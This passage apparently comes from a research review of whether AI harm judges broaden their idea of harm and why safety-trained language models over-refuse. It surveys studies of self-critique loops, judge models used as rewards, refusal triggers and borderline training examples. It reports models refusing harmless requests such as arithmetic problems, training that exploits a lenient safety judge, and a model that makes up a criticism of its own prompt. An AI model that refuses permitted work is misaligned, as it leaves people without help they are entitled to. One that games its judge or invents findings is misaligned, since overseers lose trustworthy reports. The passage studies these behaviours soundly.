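Simply telling a model to revise can also make its answers worse. In a separate test on school arithmetic, a model told to revise its work, but not told of any fault, spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a constraint by rereading the instruction, but has nothing further to consult when checking a finished sum. If they are right, repeated revision could also make harmless answers worse, since it is often unclear what a model should check to confirm that an answer is harmless enough.

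The main result held up when Kumar and colleagues replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. But most of the numerical predictions they had derived from theory failed, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the explanation. The findings also apply only partly to Constitutional AI, where the critic had access to the user's request and the relevant principle. They apply more closely to a harm judge that has access to the conversation but not the developer's instructions. Such a judge might flag a frank answer about overdoses when the missing instructions would have shown that the chatbot serves a poison control centre. When Kumar and colleagues hid only the request's constraints, the share of constraints satisfied still fell by 8 percentage points.

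### Critics that can leave an answer alone

Constitutional AI kept revising the shoplifting answer after the critic had called it perfect. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids this. A model answers a question with a constitution in its context, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on every principle. It writes a critique and a revision only if at least one rating is below 3.

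In the worked example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family. The first answer lists legal sellers in the United States and recommends checking local rules. The model gives this answer a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, so it adds a paragraph about how communities view gun ownership but keeps the original information. A critical self-assessment can therefore make an answer longer without turning it into a refusal.

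Bell and colleagues mostly chose unusual principles that the models had not learned in training, such as "Avoid anthropocentrism". On one set of 12, an outside judge found that Claude Haiku 3.5 violated 47.3% of the principles it was rated on before self-critique and 13.3% afterward. GPT-4.1-Mini's rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. These drops show that self-critique can enforce a constitution's principles, including ones unrelated to harm.

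They also compared Reflect with an adaptation of Self-Refine, an older method that can repeat feedback and revision several times. On the 12 unusual principles, Self-Refine reduced GPT-4.1-Mini's violations further than Reflect did, to 1.8% after one cycle and 1.4% after the full procedure. On a simpler constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model already violated only 0.27% of the principles. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while Self-Refine raised it to 0.60% after one cycle and 0.53% after the full procedure.

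The increase in violations could be chance, so it doesn't establish that critics do harm when there is little left to fix. The percentages match 500 prompts scored on three principles each, in which case the starting rate would be four violations and the highest would be nine. The methods differed more clearly in how much text they used. The full Self-Refine procedure used 58 times as much as a plain answer, while Reflect used about four times as much.

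Bell and colleagues also trained models on Reflect's output. A copy of GPT-4.1-Mini trained on 1,664 revised answers followed the 12 principles without seeing them, scoring 4.60 out of 5 compared with 1.68 for the original. One update was therefore enough to make the effects of self-critique last.

When Bell and colleagues ran Reflect again with the newly trained models, however, the final answers were sometimes worse than those from an ordinary model. They suspect that the trained models had learned to sound compliant, for example by naming the principles, and that this let poor answers pass the models' own checks. If so, training on self-critique made the critic too lenient, whereas concept creep would make it too strict. This explanation is only a conjecture, and the principles were mostly not about harm, but it suggests that a self-trained critic could drift toward either leniency or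 strictness.

In another test, Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" in the simpler constitution with "harmfulness" and gave the model 500 red-team prompts. Its tone became more combative, but when they read the answers, they found that it did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Its harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. This suggests that earlier training can outweigh the constitution during self-critique, which could protect a model's idea of harm from a badly worded principle but could also preserve an overly broad idea that a developer was trying to narrow by rewriting the constitution.

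### Models that write their own instructions

A critic has even more freedom when it can change the rules as well as the answers. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models from four companies repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, while their weights stayed fixed. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed.

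Stroganov ran each model nine times, three under each of three instructions. One told the model to make itself better, another told it to make itself happier, and the third gave it no goal. Runs could normally continue for up to 20 versions.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 stopped | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
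| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The two Claude models always stopped, on average after about three versions. Claude Opus usually explained that it lacked evidence for further improvement. Stroganov concludes that stopping depends on the model more than on the instruction. This is true of the Claude models, but the instruction mattered far more for the other four, which together stopped in 9 of 12 runs without a goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier, and 1 of 12 when asked to become better. Most of these models seem to have kept looking for something to change because they were told to improve, much as a critic told to find fault keeps objecting.

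GPT-4o is the most extreme case. Stroganov let one of its runs continue for 101 versions, and the model never stopped revising. Its stated reason for version 100 was that it had added "comprehensive crisis de-escalation frameworks" and wellness check-ins, yet the prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words long throughout the run. In GPT-4o's runs under the instruction to improve, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version were not in the previous one. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections and swapped labels such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". Stroganov describes these edits as having no measurable effect on behaviour. A reader who saw only the stated reasons might have inferred horizontal creep, with a growing list of harms to guard against, when the changes were mostly rewording.

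Grok-4's prompts tended to grow, especially under the instruction to improve. The three runs with that instruction hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 versions, before the model had decided to stop. Stroganov attributes this to a conflict between preserving the model's identity and obeying the instruction. GPT-5.1's prompts grew most when it tried to make itself happier, from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. The additions were mainly permissions to enjoy positive states of mind, so longer instructions weren't necessarily more cautious.

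Stroganov also links early stopping to a model's willingness to reject its own drafts. The results for Claude Opus, which discarded 72% of its drafts, and GPT-4o, which discarded less than 4%, fit this explanation. The models in between fit it less well, since Gemini-3 Pro discarded 44% but stopped early in only two of nine runs, while Grok-4 discarded 18% and stopped early in six.

In one of the test conversations, Claude Opus, playing the tester, asked a copy of itself what it would change about its instructions. The copy complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times. When the tester replied that the word did not appear at all, the copy admitted that it had made the criticism up. Constitutional AI had no comparable step in which the critic had to show that the text supported its complaint.

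The final prompts show what each model chose to write about itself, but not which cases it would call harmful. Stroganov reports that honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models and persisted through many rewrites. But the standard behind a word can change while the word stays the same, as it can in a written constitution, and nobody gave successive versions the same borderline cases to judge.

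### Which claims the experiments test

The experiments bear unequally on the three claims, about broadening, its two directions and its effect on over-refusal.

| Study | What the model or researchers repeated | Weight updates | Bearing on the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Four revisions per answer | One training round | Cannot test broadening; some evidence against growing evasiveness |
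| Nghiem and colleagues | Answering, judging and training | Five training rounds | Tests whether over-refusal grows, which the causal claim assumes; results differ by model and judge |
| Kumar and colleagues | Up to three revisions | None | Tests none of the claims; shows that answers can keep getting worse under an unchanged judge |
| Bell and colleagues | Critique and revision | One, in a side experiment | Weak evidence against broadening, since the trained critic may have become more lenient |
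| Stroganov | Rewriting system prompts | None | Relevant to broadening only by analogy |

None of the five studies tests the claim about two directions, because none compares a model's verdicts on milder harms with its verdicts on new kinds of harm. Nghiem and colleagues came closest to having the materials for part of this test, since their prompts already carry severity grades and their loop produces a new model in every round. Each successive model could grade the same prompts without seeing the official grades. If later models increasingly marked harmless prompts as mildly harmful, that would be direct evidence of vertical creep. Comparing each model's grades with its refusals would then show whether it was refusing the requests it had started grading as harmful.

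## Experiments on models as judges of harm

In experiments, people start to see milder faces as threatening when threatening faces become rare. No published study appears to have repeated this with a language model, by making harmful cases rarer and checking whether the model then labels as harmful borderline cases it used to accept. Several similar studies change the examples around a case, the information about it or the definition of harm, and record whether the model's verdict changes. Most of them leave the model's weights fixed, so they can detect drift within a conversation but not over training rounds.

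### Changing the share of harmful text

The experiment closest in design to the human studies used a tiny neural network, not a language model. Albrecht and Spektor trained it to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. When they then made the upper category rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members, although 99% of the numbers it put in that category belonged there. It had become stricter about the rare category, whereas people become looser. But the network had learned from correct answers, and regular correction makes people stricter too, so the difference may be due to feedback.

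In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to list the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They built the prompts from three datasets of online posts and comments labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity, and varied the share of harmful text between 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

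As harmful text became more common, the models' recall (the share of harmful sentences they flagged) and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) both rose. A combined score that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences was highest when about 25% of the text was harmful. Beyond that it often levelled off or fell, because the models flagged more of the harmless sentences. The models were therefore more likely to flag a sentence as harmful when harm was common, the reverse of the human effect.

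Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that models can use a long list to estimate how many sentences to pick, but not which ones. Their prompts also told the models to leave out any sentence they were unsure about. The sentences had no severity grades, so the results cannot show whether the models judged the mildest cases in particular differently.

Precision is a poor measure of a judge's standard because it depends on how common harm is. If a share r of the cases is harmful, and the judge flags a share h of the harmful cases and a share f of the harmless ones, then

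precision = h·r / (h·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful, it flags 450 harmful and 50 harmless answers, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 are harmful, it flags 45 harmful and 95 harmless answers, and its precision falls to 32% even though it flags each kind of answer at the same rate as before.

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Llama judge the toxicity dataset one sentence at a time, its precision was 28% on the original data, where 11% of sentences were toxic, and 76% on a balanced selection. In both cases its recall was 98%, and the figures imply that it flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences.

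The same thing could happen during harmlessness training. As a model's answers improve, a larger share of the answers the judge flags will be harmless, even if the judge never changes. A developer who read only the flagged answers might conclude that the judge's concept of harm had broadened. The developer could check by measuring whether the judge flags a larger share of all harmless answers than before.

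### Earlier verdicts and neighbouring comments

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 similar questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. In 15% of comparisons, a model's most frequent answer after earlier questions differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation. For questions about forum comments, the figure was 11%. Five earlier questions had about as much effect as fifty.

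Temkit concludes that models drift towards the prevailing answer, which would again be the reverse of the human effect. But the direction of the drift is doubtful. In the paper's formula, a positive score means a move towards the prevailing answer, so the average score of −0.113 after mostly "no" answers indicates a move away from it. In a follow-up on code review, two models also became more likely to answer "yes" after mostly "no" answers. For forum comments, the more cautious margin of error included zero.

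In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five open models graded 2,000 social media comments for harm in batches of 25. Moving the comments to new random batches changed between 13% and 16% of the decisions about whether a comment was harmful, while trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 6.5%. The order of the comments and their position in the batch mattered more than which comments were grouped together.

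Some models also applied a different standard when they judged comments in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments one at a time but 31% in batches, while Qwen3-4B went from 58% to 60%. Gemma-4 ranked the comments by harm about as accurately either way, so checking ranking accuracy would not have revealed the change. A model's threshold for harm can therefore shift when several comments share a prompt, but the shifts had no common direction. Xie and Alanwar also did not vary how many of the other comments in a batch were harmful.

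### Judges that keep their verdicts

Judge models respond much less to information and instructions that ought to change their verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges kept their verdicts more than 70% of the time when given extra context, such as the meaning of a slang term.

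Verdicts changed about twice as often on 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were probably absent from most of the judges' training data. The explanations also made the judges more accurate on these prompts. Alloula and colleagues infer that judges use new information mainly when they have little prior knowledge of the subject.

They also changed the definition of safety. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm would be unsafe too. This second version was in effect an instruction to expand the concept of harm vertically, to less severe cases. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under the new definitions, when they should have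 changed more than 15%.

The judges seem to have understood the definitions but not fully applied them because of what they had learned about safety. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most judges also readily applied an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. Instructions may therefore impose a new category of harm more easily than a lower threshold for a familiar one, though a test about sport is limited evidence for this.

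This rigidity is evidence against drift within a conversation, because if a developer's instructions hardly lower a judge's threshold, a run of mild answers seems unlikely to lower it much. But the batch results show that a judge can be inconsistent even when instructions hardly change its threshold.

Alloula and colleagues never changed the judges' weights, so the rigidity they found is not evidence about whether judges drift after retraining. They attribute the judges' fixed standard to earlier safety training, and a self-critique loop repeats that kind of training every round. If a round did change the standard, the same rigidity might then preserve the new one.

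Models respond to the details of a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then altered them, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule. A different judgment of an altered case is not drift, so a test for drift must keep such details constant.

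### Safety judges as rewards

A judge's mistakes do more damage when its scores serve as a reward, because training favours any answer the judge overrates. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. When they first checked Jev against human labels, it rated 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence, but it never rated a harmless answer as harmful with that much confidence. A judge whose idea of harm had become too broad would instead rate harmless answers as harmful.

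Lee and colleagues then used Jev to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. For other prompts, the models lost reward if they refused. In all 11 runs of this kind, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became less common, although in most runs they made up a larger share of the remaining harmful answers.

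Training exploited Jev's leniency as a judge more clearly when Lee and colleagues rounded the reward to 0 or 1. The rate of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run with Llama and 1.7 in another, mostly in answers about medicine and mental health. These figures rely on a second judge model and may be too high. In an audit of two other runs, people found harm in only 13% of the answers that the second judge had flagged and Jev had passed.

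If the next judge were trained on such answers as examples of safe text, it would apply a narrower definition of harm. Training against an imperfect judge therefore does not necessarily lead to concept creep.

Over-refusal also changed. Lee and colleagues measured it on XSTest's safe prompts and on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of 1,319 prompts. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, so the table has two figures for each reward.

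| Model and reward | Refused safe XSTest prompts | Refused OR-Bench-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 8% | 29% |
| Llama, Jev alone | 6%, 7% | 26%, 16% |
| Llama, Jev with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 8%, 5% | 50%, 39% |
| Qwen before training | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen, Jev alone | 10%, 21% | 48%, 77% |
| Qwen, Jev with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 10%, 7% | 74%, 18% |

With Jev alone, Llama refused fewer of the harder prompts after training, while Qwen refused far more. Jev stayed the same throughout each run, so a broadening standard in the judge cannot explain Qwen's increase. Refusing harmless prompts also lowered the reward. Qwen may have come to classify more requests as harmful, but Lee and colleagues did not have it judge them.

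The results with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, offer limited support for the claim that a broader idea of harm causes over-refusal. In the audit, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers about which Jev was uncertain. When it decided such cases in training, Llama refused more of the harder prompts, which is consistent with the claim. But Qwen's results were inconsistent. Compared with training on Jev alone, its refusals rose from 48% to 74% in one run and fell from 77% to 18% in the other.

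### A test with graded cases

A direct test would give the same cases to the version of the model from each training round and ask whether each case is harmful. Suppose the first version classifies damaging lies about living people as harmful, but not lies about the dead. Its developers could then write cases of both kinds at several levels of severity. Each cell in the table shows what a rise in "harmful" verdicts would mean.

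| Case | Familiar kind: a living teacher | New kind: a dead teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: a false accusation of abusing pupils | No creep, since the first version already objects | Horizontal creep |
| Mild: an exaggerated story about the teacher's temper | Vertical creep | Creep in both directions |
| Harmless: a true story about the teacher's love of chess | More false alarms | More false alarms |

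People would have to grade the cases for seriousness before training began. If they thought the false accusation was less serious when the teacher was dead, that case would need a worse lie to be as serious as the one with a living teacher.

The model should judge each case in a fresh conversation, because earlier verdicts and neighbouring cases can affect its verdict. It should judge several rewordings of each case to show how much its verdicts vary by chance. They would probably vary more for new kinds of harm, since Alloula and colleagues found judges less settled on unfamiliar material. But chance should change verdicts in both directions, while creep would mostly change them from "harmless" to "harmful". If 10% of verdicts in a cell of 200 cases were "harmful", the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so small changes would be hard to detect in a single round.

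The researchers should report the share of "harmful" verdicts in every cell, because correlations can miss vertical creep. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, the judges' scores all correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet the most lenient and harshest judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Testing whether broadening causes over-refusal would take two versions of the training loop. In one, each round's model would judge the answers used to train the next, while the other would use the first judge in every round. After each round, the researchers would also ask the model to help with each case, in a separate conversation from the one in which it judged the case. If broadening causes over-refusal, refusals should rise mainly in the loop with changing judges, and mainly on cases that the model had begun to call harmful.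 Each loop would need several runs, since Qwen ended up refusing 48% of the harder prompts in one run and 77% in another under the same reward.

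## Experiments on why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests

A model can learn to refuse more harmless requests even when the judge used in its training never changes, as Qwen did when trained against Jev. The main explanation that doesn't require a broader idea of harm is that a model trained to refuse harmful prompts also begins to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. Of the four possible sources of more refusals, this is the closest to a reaction to surface wording, though the resemblance can go deeper than a single word.

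Several recent experiments changed the prompts or responses used in training to test whether a broader idea of harm causes over-refusal. They can't show whether the idea broadens over training rounds, because each followed a single course of training.

### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for harmless content that a model comes to associate with refusing. Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example doesn't show which part of the request is the reason for the refusal. The model may therefore also associate refusing with the harmless parts, such as asking for help, making a video or endorsing a product.

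The researchers extracted these triggers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each harmful training prompt, GPT-4o listed the harmless events and rewrote the prompt, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they ran the extraction again. One harmful prompt was about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. The resulting trigger was about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

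GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 kept every person, object and action but changed the words. Level 2 could drop one of these elements, and Level 3 could drop any number. At Level 3, the filing-cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Xue and colleagues then trained two small open models to minimise

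total loss = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with helpful answers)

With α at 1, the models were trained only on refusals, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 then refused 96% of even the Level 3 prompts. This is unsurprising, since nothing in that training encouraged it to answer. The results with α at 0.2 are more informative.

| Harmless prompt | Llama 3 refusals, before and after training | Llama 2 refusals, before and after training |
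|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 4%, 71% | 22%, 67% |
| Level 1 | 3%, 71% | 17%, 66% |
| Level 2 | 3%, 64% | 15%, 62% |
| Level 3 | 2%, 45% | 3%, 32% |

Refusals fell as the prompts moved away from the training data, as the resemblance explanation predicts. Llama 2 showed part of this decline before training, but training raised its refusal rate by about 45 percentage points for the extracted triggers and only 29 for Level 3. Changing only the wording made almost no difference. The models had therefore learned more than a list of alarming words, and substituting a harmless synonym would not always get the model to answer.

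In the most extreme result, Llama 3 went from refusing no grade-school maths problems to refusing 96% of them after training, even though the training included about 22,000 ordinary prompts with helpful answers. It's hard to see how an expanded idea of harm could cover arithmetic. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%.

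They counted refusals crudely, by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a similar search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% when a judge assessed the whole answer, because the model often opened with a refusal and then helped. The search undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5. Errors of this size could affect the smaller differences in the table, but they could not explain a rise from 0% to 96%.

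Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's internal states at the final token and found that the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues found that the state at that token mainly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Any two prompts the model is about to refuse would look alike there, whatever the reason for the refusal.

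### How one example changes the answer to another

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a mathematical version of the resemblance explanation. When a model trains on a harmful prompt x paired with a refusal, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the answers to the two prompts depend on the same weights. If they depend on many of the same weights, an update that makes the model refuse a question about killing a person will also change its answer about killing a Python process. The calculation covers only the first token of each answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

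The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes and stayed fairly stable throughout fine-tuning. If K is that stable, refusals could spread without any change in which prompts the model treats as related.

But the published measure gives the size of the effect and not its direction, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that refusals rise. The lookalikes also had higher K values with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts had with each other, so the measure must pick up something besides a resemblance to harmful requests.

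The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe refusals to see how refusals developed. Afterwards, the models refused between 21% and 34% of the safe XSTest prompts. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that resembled them rose together during training.

The researchers also tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was to refuse a request to describe how a hurricane forms. This probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, which implies that it fell later. An early peak that fades looks more like a crude habit of refusing, which the ordinary examples then correct, than a gradual broadening of the model's idea of harm. If that idea were slowly expanding, the model should refuse clearly harmful requests first, then doubtful ones, and harmless ones like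 the hurricane question last, if at all.

The evidence for such a peak is thin, though. It comes from one prompt on the smallest model, and the same probability fluctuated only slightly in the two larger models. That probability is the sum for a list of response openings that includes "No," so it isn't a rate of actual refusals. Refusals of the lookalikes rose steadily rather than peaking early, which fits both explanations. Even a peak within one course of fine-tuning wouldn't rule out slower broadening over many rounds.

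The paper's proposed remedy tests the explanation more directly. Before safety training, the researchers trained the models' early and middle layers to represent harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes differently, which lowered K between the two groups. They then ran the same safety training as before. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which they had not used in training, refusals fell from 66% to 29% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 15% in Llama 3. Safety on harmful prompts dropped by only one or two percentage points.

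This is good evidence that over-refusal depends on how similarly a model represents harmful and harmless prompts. It is less useful for deciding between the two explanations, because the extra training that taught the models to separate these prompts could equally be described as giving them a more accurate idea of harm.

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the harmful training prompts the same and changed the responses. A typical response in safety training opens with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained models on the refusal alone, the explanation alone, or both, using 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary ones for each model. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including several variations on the refusal and the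 explanation.

| Training response to harmful prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% |

The harmful prompts in the last column come from MaliciousInstruct, one of two sets that Kim and Kim used. Partial or overcautious responses to safe prompts did not count as answers. Mistral-7B followed the same pattern in the training conditions that both models shared, answering 49% of safe prompts after training on refusals with reasons and 75% after training on reasons alone.

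Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons raised over-refusal almost as much as putting a refusal there, though the phrase expresses no opinion about harm. This suggests that over-refusal did not come from what the models had learned about harm, because the harmful prompts and the objections to them were the same whatever the opening. Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening encourages a model to link superficial features of the prompt to a standard response. Once a model has written an opening that always preceded an objection in training, it is likely to continue with an objection.

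They also tried to attach refusals to particular words. In each of five versions of the training data, a stock refusal appeared only when the prompt contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "drug", while all other harmful prompts received reasons alone. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as shooting photographs, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. For "drug", the figure fell from 80% to 70%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in every other version, so attaching refusals to the word explains only a small part of the drop.

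These results make it less likely that self-critique causes over-refusal simply by filling the training data with discussion of harm. The models trained on reasons alone answered far more harmless requests than those trained on refusals with reasons, though their training data contained as many objections. Constitutional AI likewise trained its model on revised answers that often explained an objection, which may be part of why Bai and colleagues saw so little evasiveness. But Kim and Kim's reasons all concerned harmful requests. A critic told to find fault could also produce objections to harmless answers, and their experiment didn't test what a model would learn from those.

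### The effect of borderline examples

Developers can also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers. An early result suggested that this could easily fix the problem. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduced a method that taught Llama 3 70B to stop and refuse at any point in an answer. The method cut the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 70.6% to 8.8%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. After the researchers added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, refusals fell to 18.0%, while the attack success rate rose to 13.2%.

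The researchers measured the improvement on the remaining XSTest prompts, which follow the same patterns as the 200 they had trained on. Later work found smaller gains on a different benchmark. When *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added XSTest prompts to ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of the harder OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, but Llama 3 stayed at 59% and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 72% to 69%. On XSTest itself, the gains were only 2 to 8 percentage points, but these models had started with over-refusal rates far below 64%, so they had less room to improve.

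The choice of examples seems to matter more than the number. Xue and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused 57% of the harmless requests in Koala, a collection of everyday dialogue, with 22,000 general examples, but only 21% with 248 examples built from the harmful training prompts. When the researchers replaced those 248 examples with their Level 2 and Level 3 rewordings, refusals rose to 55% and 60%, respectively.

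One drawback of the matched examples was that Llama 3 answered 8% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 1.4%. Most of the refusal rates that Xue and colleagues report for harmless prompts are also higher than before safety training, although they write that their method brings them lower. The Koala rate, for example, was 5% before safety training.

Examples work best when they closely match the harmful prompts, which gives the resemblance explanation only moderate support. A helpful answer about opening a filing cabinet might teach the model that cabinets are no reason to refuse, or that opening one is harmless. Either lesson would reduce refusals, but only the second would change the model's idea of harm.

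### Separating refusal from judgement

If a model refuses requests because they resemble ones it was trained to refuse, its refusals can look just like concept creep. Suppose a model refuses a request when the request's refusal score is above zero, and three requests all start at −4. In every training round, the model practises refusing a prompt that asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, which raises each request's score by twice its similarity to that prompt.

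| Request | Similarity | Score added per round | First refused after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting back into one's own wifi | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Using a café's wifi without buying anything | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Choosing a network name that mocks the neighbour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7 |

The similarities never changed and the model never judged anything, yet an observer would see refusals spread to a milder case and then to a new kind of case, as in vertical and horizontal creep. Real training also includes ordinary examples that make refusals less likely, so the spread would be less regular. Even so, we can't tell which of the two explanations is right from a list of the requests a model refuses, whatever their order.

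Asking a model whether a request is harmful could help show whether it refuses because it judges the request harmful or out of habit, as long as the question separates the two. Zhao and colleagues did this by asking their models whether a request could cause harm and allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". A model that merely tends to refuse will lean towards "No", while a model that considers the request harmful should answer "Certainly".

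Zhao and colleagues also used the models' internal states to classify harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. This method classified 100% of the prompts as harmless in Llama 2, 92% in Qwen2 and 79% in Llama 3. If it reads the models' judgements correctly, misjudged harm could explain at most about a fifth of the over-refusals in Llama 3 and a smaller share in the others. However, internal states may not be a reliable guide to those judgements. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* grouped XSTest prompts by their internal states without using labels, and no layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with even 76% accuracy.

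Research on how refusal works inside models gives the idea of harm a larger role. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal state between matched requests and found that its refusals responded to a signal of harm, but not to the wider moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. If training strengthened that signal for milder cases, the model might refuse more often. But about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content altogether, so other influences could play a large part. Llama was an exception because its refusals did respond to broad moral content.

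*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that when an intervention made a model refuse more, the harmless prompts it newly refused lay closer to the boundary with harmful ones than those it still answered. This suggests that judgement has some influence on over-refusal, but resemblance to harmful prompts would produce the same result, because prompts near the boundary also tend to look like harmful ones.

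In the small open models tested in these experiments, resemblance explains most over-refusal better than a broader idea of harm does. Of the two, only resemblance accounts for the refused maths problems and the effect of "Thank you for asking!". It is unknown whether resemblance would also explain any growth in over-refusal over many rounds of self-critique.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) provides much of the method for testing whether a model's harm ratings rise for requests it newly refuses. Its 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, and each comes with two paraphrases. A model predicts whether it will refuse a request and rates the harm from 1 to 5, then receives the same request in a fresh conversation. Researchers could repeat this after every training round and compare the ratings. Asking for the rating and the prediction separately would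 be safer, since a model that has just predicted a refusal may give a high rating to match.

The best requests for this purpose would include harmless ones that resemble the harmful training prompts, like the filing-cabinet trigger, and slightly harmful ones unlike anything in the training data. New refusals should appear mainly in the first group if resemblance causes them, and mainly in the second if vertical creep does.

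A change in the reasons a model gives for refusing could add to this evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by their stated rationale, such as the model's guidelines, its inability or a problem with the request. If a model used to cite its guidelines and later began to describe who might be hurt, its idea of harm might have broadened. But stated reasons can be stock phrases. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of Kim and Kim's models declined to explain anything that could "potentially cause harm or damage" and urged caution when handling balloons. A new reason is stronger evidence if it names a specific harm and the model also rates the request as harmful when asked only to judge it.

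## Over-refusal in successive released models

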